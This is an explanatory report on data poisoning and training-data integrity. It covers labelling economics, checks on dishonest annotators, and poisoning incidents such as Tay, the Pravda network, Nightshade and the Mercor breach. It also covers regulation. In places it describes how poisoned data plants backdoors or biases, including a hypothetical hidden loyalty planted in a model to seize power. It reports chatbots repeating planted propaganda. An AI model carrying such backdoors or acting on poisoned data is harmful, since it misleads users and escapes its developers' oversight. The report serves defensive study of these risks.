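The estimate assumes that people write 30 words a minute, without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. That is about a fifth of a cent per word, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words. At this rate, GPT-4's training data would have cost about 300 times as much as training the model, and DeepSeek-V3's about 6,000 times as much. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is well above the range in the paper's summary. The rate is deliberately low. Writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 at this rate, while the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th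 edition before printing costs.

The figures are part of an argument about what developers owe to writers, and no company's accounts include the money. The same method can estimate the cost of having people read the data as a security check. If people read 240 words a minute, eight times the writing speed Kandpal and Raffel use, then reading costs an eighth as much as writing at the same wage. A collection that would cost $10 billion to write would cost $1.25 billion to read once. At that price, each page would get one inattentive reader, who would probably notice a run of gibberish but could not tell whether a plausible claim about a medicine was false.

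### One label each, or three

A developer with a fixed budget can label many examples once or fewer examples several times. Suppose annotators get 20% of yes-or-no labels wrong, at random and independently. A majority vote among three is wrong when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. It looks like an obvious purchase, but Angluin and Laird's bound for random noise points the other way. The number of examples a learner needs grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate of the labels it trains on. For a learner that would need 1,000 perfectly labelled examples, the bound works out as follows:

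| Labels per example | Error rate after voting | Examples needed | Labels to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2,778 | 2,778 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 1,594 | 4,783 |

Labelling each example once takes 2.8 times as many labels as would be needed without noise, and labelling each example three times takes 4.8 times as many, so single labelling is about two-fifths cheaper. Using ImageNet's method and asking a third person only when the first two disagree lowers the average to 2.32 labels per example and the factor from 4.8 to 3.7, which is still higher than the 2.8 for single labelling.

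The 20% has nothing special about it. Write a for 1 − 2η, which is 1 when annotators are perfect and 0 when they guess. A vote among three changes a to a(3 − a²)/2, and the number of labels needed with triple labelling, divided by the number needed with single labelling, is

12 / (3 − a²)²

Under the bound, triple labelling needs between 1.33 times as many labels as single labelling, when annotators barely beat guessing, and 3 times as many, when they are perfect, so it never saves labels.

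Triple labelling reduces the number of examples needed, which matters if they are expensive. When 20% of labels are wrong, it is cheaper than single labelling if an example costs more than 1.7 times as much as a label. If a hospital scan costs $500 to obtain and $100 to label, then for each example needed with error-free labels, single labelling costs 2.78 × $600, or about $1,670, and triple labelling costs 1.59 × $800, or about $1,280. For photographs from the web, which cost almost nothing to obtain, the figures are $278 and $478 at the same price per label.

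Experiments agree with much of this. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) simulated annotators with different error rates and found that repeated labelling sometimes improved the trained model and sometimes didn't. It had a considerable advantage when obtaining the examples cost money, and relabelling a carefully chosen set of examples was generally better than relabelling everything. They also found cases in which repetition was worth the money even when labels were not especially cheap, which the bound doesn't predict. The bound applies to a learner that picks from a fixed list the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, and a real model that memorises wrong labels may gain more from clean ones. A model that has already seen plenty of examples also learns little from more.

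Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2018) argued more firmly for single labels in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*. They proved that, with their training method, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly if the annotators' quality is above a threshold. They tested the method on ImageNet with simulated workers and on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with real crowd labels. A developer who hires very careless annotators can't rely on the result, because it doesn't favour single labels below the threshold.

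### What the second label reveals

All of these calculations assume that annotators' errors are random. Having several people label the same example also helps a developer look for dishonest annotators, because it shows who keeps disagreeing with the others.

Suppose one annotator submits 1,000 false yes-or-no labels. With one label per example, all 1,000 enter the training set. If two honest annotators also label each example and the majority label is used, a false label gets through only when at least one of them makes a mistake. If each errs 20% of the time, this happens on 36% of the examples, so about 360 false labels get through. If each errs only 5% of the time, about 98 do. Even at the 20% error rate, the developer would quickly notice the dishonest annotator, who would be outvoted on 64% of the examples, compared with 16% for an honest one.

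Relabelling a sample of each annotator's work can reveal carelessness without collecting three labels for every example. If a second person relabels 100 of an annotator's 1,000 examples, the cost rises by 10%. When there are two possible labels, two people who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of examples, while someone who clicks at random agrees with an honest colleague on 50%. Over 100 shared examples, that difference is nearly four standard deviations. This check would not expose someone who falsifies only ten chosen labels, because on average only one of them would be in the sample.

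The method of Khetan and colleagues can partly replace repeated labelling. It can estimate how reliable each annotator is even when each item has only one label, by comparing the labels with the predictions of the model being trained. Annotators whose labels often differ from the predictions get less weight. This should work against scattered carelessness, but the model learned from the same labels. If one dishonest firm supplied most of the labels for some subject, the model's predictions will match the firm's labels, and the method will treat the honest minority as unreliable.

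A sensible compromise is to label most examples once and send a second firm a random sample, plus any examples on subjects an attacker would care about. The second firm's answers are worth the money only if different people produce them. Specialists can register with several platforms, so two firms might send the same comparison to the same person. They might also send it to two people who consult the same chatbot.

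### Substitutes and whom they require the developer to trust

Developers have several ways to buy fewer labels, and each gives more influence over the model to somebody else.

In active learning, the model chooses which examples people should label. Suppose an insurer has sorted 1,000 claims by a risk score and wants to find the score above which an expert would call a claim suspicious. Labelling every claim takes 1,000 judgments. If the expert instead labels the middle claim, the insurer can discard the half that the answer settles and repeat the process with the rest, which takes about ten judgments. Real problems rarely divide so neatly, but the principle is the same. With fewer answers, each one matters more. If the expert is wrong 20% of the time, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 11%, and one early mistake puts the boundary far from the right place. The insurer would do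 well to spend some of the saving on second opinions. It also has to trust whoever supplies the unlabelled claims, because they can submit ambiguous ones that the model is likely to select.

Programmatic labelling replaces individual labels with rules. In Snorkel, a system that researchers at Stanford University developed, an expert writes short programs such as "if the message contains this phrase, call it spam". Each rule labels every example it applies to at almost no cost, and the rules may contradict one another. The system estimates how accurate each rule is from how often the rules agree, without needing correct answers. A simple version of the calculation uses three rules that label every example as one of two classes and err independently. Let c₁₂ be twice the agreement rate of rules 1 and 2, minus 1, and define c₁₃ and c₂₃ in the same way. Then

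accuracy of rule 1 = (1 + √(c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃)) / 2

If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%, the formula gives accuracies of 90% for rule 1, 80% for rule 2 and 70% for rule 3.

The formula fails badly if the rules are not independent. If someone submits the same rule twice under different names, c₁₂ equals 1 and the other two values equal each other, so the formula rates both copies as 100% accurate. A faulty rule also concentrates its errors in one place, as an attacker would. But a developer can read twenty rules in an afternoon, much faster than anyone could read a million labels. The developer must trust the few people who write the rules and the owners of any word lists or databases the rules use.

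A model that first learns from unlabelled pictures or web text needs relatively few labels afterwards. That is why Levine and Feizi's voting defence withstood far more changed labels than added pictures. A developer who buys fewer labels can spend more on checking each one, but almost all of the training signal then comes from the strangers who wrote the text and uploaded the pictures.

Models can also provide the feedback. One model compares two answers against written principles and records which is better, and another trains on the records. The developer pays for a little computing time per extra comparison instead of an expert's hourly rate, so it can collect millions. But the grader's faults affect every judgment. Asking the grader three times corrects random errors but not a bias it learned in training. A biased teacher model can also pass on a preference through answers that look harmless.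 The developer has to trust the grader's makers, everyone who could write to its training data, and the author of the principles.

Automatic tests are another alternative, and labelling firms are moving towards them. According to 茄子, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated software environments in which models practise tasks, on July 9, 2026. One test can judge thousands of attempts, so each judgment costs very little, but a mistake in the test can affect all of them. In a few fields, labels can come from physical experiments. Goldman describes drug companies that run laboratory experiments on proteins proposed by a model and train on the results. Someone in the laboratory could still falsify those labels, but an annotator could not.

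### Pay, speed and the quality of labels

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) classes ImageNet's labelling as "ghost work", a term from the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri for paid labour that a product's users never see. Much of the public debate has been about fairness. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, critics attacked OpenAI for having toxic text labelled by workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour. That criticism concerned the workers' treatment and does not show how accurate their labels were.

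How annotators are paid is more clearly linked to quality than how much they are paid. If a task pays five cents, a worker who spends five seconds on it, as the Mechanical Turk workers in Northcutt and colleagues' audit did, earns $36 an hour. One who takes 67 seconds, like the experts in the same study, earns $2.69 an hour. Payment per item therefore greatly reduces careful workers' hourly earnings and rewards workers for pasting in a chatbot's answer, as perhaps a third or more did in Veselovsky and colleagues' first study.

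Higher pay doesn't necessarily make workers more accurate. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, offered Mechanical Turk workers different amounts for putting images in order and solving word puzzles. People who received more did more tasks, but not more accurately. Almost anyone could do those tasks. For a legal or medical question, higher pay can at least attract someone who knows the answer, and this is presumably what model developers are buying at $400 an hour.

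Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but the developer then needs another way to check that annotators did the work. Developers often reject answers that differ from the majority or pay a bonus for matching it. Annotators soon learn to give the answer they expect from others. An honest annotator with an unusual but defensible view of a toxic comment loses money by giving that view. Three annotators who agree with each other to give a false answer all collect the bonus.

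## Incidents, field reports and surveys of practitioners

Companies that find poisoned data in their systems have little reason to disclose it, so most of what outsiders know about real attacks comes from apologies, press reports, a few engineers' accounts and the attackers' announcements. These sources may show that someone tried to corrupt a model, that corrupted data reached a training set, or that a model changed as a result. Journalists often present evidence of an attempt as evidence that the model changed.

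| Case | What happened | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users got a Microsoft chatbot to post abuse | An attempt and changed output, by an unexplained route |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Spammers reported spam as legitimate mail | At least four large attempts |
| Pravda network, 2025 | About 150 sites republished pro-Russian claims | Chatbots repeated some claims, for disputed reasons |
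| Nightshade, from 2023 | Artists altered pictures to spoil image generators | Attempts, and changed models in the laboratory |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Website owners fed faulty text to crawlers | An attempt, and 14 documents in a public web archive |
| Mercor, 2026 | Hackers took data from a supplier of training examples | A theft, with no known alteration |

### What Tay learned

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016. It was offline within days, after posting racist and other offensive messages. There is little evidence that Tay was a case of data poisoning, though people still cite it as the classic example.

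At the launch, Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had trained Tay's language on anonymised public data, and that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its replies to each person. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes how Tay began by parroting users and later produced offensive posts of its own. Parroting requires no learning, so a user who gets a program to repeat whatever they tell it has exploited a badly designed feature without changing the model.

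Tay's own posts are harder to explain. The program may have stored recent conversations and drawn on them when it composed replies, or Microsoft may have been retraining the model on them. Only retraining would clearly be poisoning under the definition used here. In its apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited an unspecified vulnerability. That description fits a flaw in a feature at least as well as it fits corrupted training data.

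Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that the account posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended it. Spread over a full day, that is more than one a second, so nobody could have read them all before they appeared. Whatever the mechanism, Microsoft had let strangers influence a public system faster than its staff could check the results.

### Spammers who voted on their own mail

Google's account of attacks on Gmail is more informative because the company could observe them from the inside. Gmail's users can mark a message as spam or "not spam", and the filter learns from their reports. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts to mislead the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping to shift the filter's boundary between spam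 and legitimate mail in their favour.

This shows that people with a financial motive repeatedly tried to change the filter. Bursztein does not report whether any of them succeeded. He recommends three defences: limiting how much any user or group can contribute to the training data, comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and requiring it to pass a test on a fixed set of known examples before release.

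Limiting how many reports each account can contribute makes an attack more expensive but not impossible. Suppose honest users send a million reports, never more than ten each, and an attacker sends another million from 1,000 accounts, supplying half of the training data. If the filter uses at most ten reports per account, the attacker's share falls to about 1%, and getting it back to half would take 100,000 accounts. Bursztein describes an active black market in accounts, and says that limits on what each account can do are a major reason for it.

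He also counts the abuse of ratings as poisoning. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews for CNN's app to lower its ranking. This shows only that people will organise to abuse a feedback system, because ratings can lower a ranking without anyone training a model on them.

### The Pravda network and two ways into a chatbot

The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Russian claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites a count of about 150 sites by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The sites copied material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. About 40 were in Russian and had domain names that referred to regions of Ukraine.

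In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the sites were aimed more at chatbots than at people. Its researchers called this "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). In a later article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda. Low readership is consistent with this theory, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of the sites. But copying articles automatically costs very little, so a propagandist might keep a site going even if it attracted few readers.

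NewsGuard then tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that 33% of the answers repeated the false claims. A chatbot may repeat a claim because the developer trained its model on the network's pages, in which case the claim is in the weights. It may also search the web when the user asks the question, find one of the pages and summarise it. Searching does not change the weights, and another search may give a different answer.

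NewsGuard's own statement that the Pravda network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots, quoted by Meduza (2025), suggests the second route. In the peer-reviewed study *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (October 2025) questioned chatbots under controlled conditions and found little evidence of grooming. They attributed the chatbots' references to the network to data voids, subjects on which a search turns up few reliable pages. If almost nobody except the network has written about a supposed event in a small Ukrainian town, a chatbot that searches for the event will find the network's pages.

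The disagreement comes partly from the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked about stories it had selected because the network spread them, so its 33% does not measure how often chatbots repeat propaganda in general. Alyukov and colleagues call their audit preliminary and narrow, and its result may not extend to other subjects or chatbots.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) refers to research suggesting that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids. Lawfare distinguishes between a chatbot accidentally picking up a widely copied falsehood and a deliberate attempt to corrupt it. An attacker who deliberately fills a data void manipulates the chatbot without interfering with its training.

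The speed of the effect can help show whether a false claim reached a chatbot through training or through search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim less than a day later. That is far too soon for a developer to have collected the page, trained a model and released it, so despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching. A better test for the Pravda claims would be to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off. If the false answers disappear when search is off, better search results will fix the problem. Otherwise, the developer has to clean the data and retrain the model.

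There is firmer evidence that Russian propaganda gets into the web collections used for training. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM* how they built a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They blocked web domains listed as known propaganda outlets but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the documents.

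The training set kept 77.5 billion tokens of Russian. If the deleted documents were of average length, they held about 4 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the model's 2 trillion training tokens. That is twice the poisoning rate Zhang, Rando and colleagues used to shift their models' answers about products and facts. The comparison probably overstates the danger, because their poison repeated a few claims, while the deleted documents covered many subjects and must have included ordinary history and news. Most writers of propaganda did not have language models in mind, so little of this text may have been poisoning in the strict sense, but a model trained on it could still pick up the bias.

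### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly to protest against developers who use their work without permission. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which computer scientists at the University of Chicago described in 2023 and released to artists in January 2024. People downloaded it about 250,000 times in the first five days.

Nightshade applies Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision technique to image generators. For example, it slightly alters an artist's picture of a dog so that a generator's feature extractor gives it features close to those of a cat. A generator trained on enough of these pictures begins to draw cats when asked for dogs.

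In *Nightshade* (2023), Shan, Ding and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt one subject in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. They argued that so few are enough because even a huge training set has relatively few pictures of any one subject, and the altered pictures compete only with those. The damage also spread to related subjects, and when they attacked many subjects at once, the model lost much of its general ability to produce meaningful images. But the Stable Diffusion XL test trained a finished model further on new pictures. It did not measure how many altered pictures an attacker would need to put in the original training set, or how many would get through the developer's filters.

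The strongest reply came in 2025 from Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, whose program LightShed detected Nightshade's alterations with 99.98% accuracy and could remove much of their effect. Because Nightshade is free to download, they could run it on their own pictures and train a network on the difference between the originals and the altered versions. Usually attackers have this advantage, because they can study a published filter. Artists can't easily respond by using a new version of Nightshade, since pictures already online keep the old alterations.

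The Chicago team has said it wants to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that buying licences becomes the better choice. Nightshade could achieve this without damaging any commercial model if developers spent enough on detection. But running a detector over a large collection takes only computing time, not human judgment, so that expense alone seems unlikely to persuade a developer to buy licences.

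Poison Fountain, the service whose pages Zhang, Jiang and colleagues later looked for in Common Crawl, began in January 2026. According to a report in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, a handful of people in the AI industry started it and were asking website owners to add links that lead crawlers to faulty text. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) says they also wanted to draw attention to the models' vulnerability.

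The 14 documents found in the archive show that the material can reach a source of training data, but nobody has shown that it harmed a model. Large effects are unlikely because the documents have no trigger and correct pages on the same subjects dilute their effect. By announcing the campaign, its organizers also told developers which pages to look for.

### The breach at Mercor

The protesters depended on a crawler picking up their text, but someone who broke into a labelling firm could alter examples that developers had already agreed to use. In March 2026 hackers got into Mercor, the supplier of expert training data, after attacking software unrelated to labelling.

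The break-in started with Trivy, a program that scans other software for security flaws. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace what happened next at LiteLLM, the open-source library they run, which connects programs to AI services. LiteLLM's automatic release system ran a compromised copy of Trivy, which could read the passwords for publishing new versions because the release system kept them where every step had access to them. On March 24 the attackers used these passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. (A press report gives March 27, but Dholakia and Jaff give the time to the minute.)

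The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that people download LiteLLM 97 million times a month. At that rate, there would be about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would have been older versions. The malicious code searched each computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

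LiteLLM's release system had fetched Trivy without specifying a fixed, verified version. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found the same weakness in lists of image links. Dholakia and Jaff have adopted much the same remedy, pinning each component to an exact version by its hash. They also plan to wait before installing new versions, to give others time to find problems.

*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It was unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, but security researchers thought the gang had begun working with the group behind the LiteLLM attack.

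Based on the hackers' claims and court filings, The Next Web lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. These categories account for all four terabytes, but one of the larger ones could easily include stolen training examples, since a million written examples of 1,000 words each would take up only about six gigabytes. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, says it is unclear how much annotated data or information about developers' methods was exposed. The seller reportedly asked for $1 million and remained free to sell further copies.

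Meta paused its work with Mercor within days. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the *Wall Street Journal*, and counts at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April. Mercor disputes their claims. 茄子 wrote on July 22 that Meta had not resumed the work. OpenAI investigated the breach but continued its projects with Mercor, according to The Next Web.

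The hackers are not known to have altered any training data. Social Media Today wrote that the breach could have compromised the data's integrity, but the more detailed accounts describe only theft. The possibility is still worth taking seriously because a stolen access key often lets its holder change files as well as read them. To rule out changes, Mercor or its customers would have to compare the current data with copies or hashes made before March 24.

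A later breach shows how theft can lead to tampering. Inc. Russia reports that on October 24, 2026, attackers entered the systems of Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, and exposed customers' datasets and model weights. Cursor, a customer that makes programming tools, said the attacker then used exposed login details to publish a malicious software extension. The attacker went from reading the supplier's files to publishing the extension within about a week, though the target was software and not training data.

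Stolen information could also help someone poison data later. Annotator instructions and reviewer rules would show which false answers a reviewer is likely to accept. Recordings of successful interviews and copies of identity documents might help an impostor get hired as an expert. It is unknown whether anyone has used the Mercor data this way.

Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as Mercor's customers, and Meta was one until the pause. An attacker inside a shared supplier could reach several competing models at once. Comparing the models might not expose the attack, because they could all give the same wrong answer. Reaching several models would be harder if the supplier kept each customer's work in a separate system with separate access keys.

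### Asking practitioners

Surveys could in principle show how common such attacks are, but the best-known study of practitioners, now mostly of historical interest, measured what they feared. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published interviews with 28 organisations. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, more than chose any other. Kumar and colleagues thought this might be because of Tay's fame, although the Tay incident may not have been poisoning.

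In a later and larger study, *Towards more practical threat models in artificial intelligence security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They found that the attacks researchers study are relevant to real systems, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that outsiders rarely have. This agrees with the classifier experiments, where success rates fell sharply when the attacker did not know the victim's network.

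Neither study gives a usable rate of successful attacks. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a guide by a security company, says that none of the survey or analyst sources it checked had one. The compliance company IO reported in 2025 that 26% of about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year. Specialists find poisoning hard to detect, so it would be surprising if so many organisations had detected it. If 2% had really found poisoned data, and a quarter of the others said yes because they had found bad data of some kind, the survey would still have shown about 26%. A better survey would ask what the respondents had found, how they knew it was deliberate and whether a model had changed.

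Vectra AI also says the threat is no longer theoretical, citing malware in a popular model repository and a laboratory study of medical text. The malware can infect the computer of anyone who downloads it, but it is not corrupted training data. Both point to real problems, but neither shows that anyone has poisoned a model in use.

### What the lack of a confirmed case would mean

No incident described here is a confirmed case of an attacker changing a large model in public use by corrupting its training data. The closest is the Wikipedia editing traced in *Small edits, large models*, but it isn't clear that the advocates meant to change a model.

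Even a thorough search that found no confirmed attack would be weak evidence that nobody had succeeded. Suppose ten attacks have succeeded. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be about one in a thousand, so finding none would be good evidence against attacks of that kind. If each had only a 5% chance, all ten would stay hidden about 60% of the time. Attacks that make a model visibly worse are closer to the 50% case, while backdoors are closer to the 5% case because neither ordinary use nor standard tests would reveal them.

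Someone who came across a backdoor might not recognise it. A wrong answer looks like one of the mistakes that models make anyway, and tracing it to particular documents requires the training data, which most companies keep private. A company that found the cause would have commercial reasons to fix it quietly. The attackers with the most serious aims would also be the most careful. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers someone who plants a hidden loyalty in an advanced model in order to seize power. Such a person would want no visible effect until the model was in an important position.

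None of this is evidence that hidden attacks have taken place. The same lack of reports would result if attackers had found phishing or ordinary hacking easier and never targeted training data. To distinguish hidden attacks from an absence of attacks, researchers would need access to training data and tests with a known chance of finding a planted backdoor.

### Official guidance and the law

Governments have mostly responded with advice. NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives developers, buyers and regulators common names for attacks and describes known defences and their limits. It is voluntary, though a customer could make parts of it binding by contract.

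In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on securing the data used in AI. It recommends recording where data came from, checking hashes, digitally signing changes and storing data on trusted systems. It also warns about expired domains and well-timed edits to Wikipedia, the two weaknesses that Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues had measured. This guidance is voluntary too, and its methods can't expose a dishonest annotator's labels, because those labels were already false when they were first recorded.

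The European Union's AI Act is binding, and two of its articles directly address the problem. They apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Article 10 requires developers to manage their training, validation and test data properly. They must consider where the data came from and how they collected, labelled and cleaned it. The data must also be, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

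Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (which the article calls data poisoning) or on pretrained components. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

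Articles 10 and 15(5) cover different kinds of corrupted data. A mislabelled scan is an error under Article 10 whoever caused it. Clean-label poisoning might pass a check for errors, but it would still fall under Article 15(5). The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits a hacker or a stranger on the web better than an annotator who has permission to submit labels, so courts may have to decide how far Article 15(5) covers insiders.

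The Act sets no permitted poison rate and no minimum number of examples to inspect, and leaves such details largely to technical standards. Any standard will be limited, because a regulator can verify that a company recorded its sources and ran a filter, but no known test can show that the finished model has no backdoor.

The EU has also postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk just because someone could build a hiring system on it. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including adequate cybersecurity, but none of the provisions for these models sets out anti-poisoning measures as explicitly as Article 15(5). A company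 that builds a hiring system on someone else's model could therefore be responsible for resisting attacks on training data it has never seen. It would have to get assurances from its supplier, which may in turn be relying on assurances from a labelling firm.
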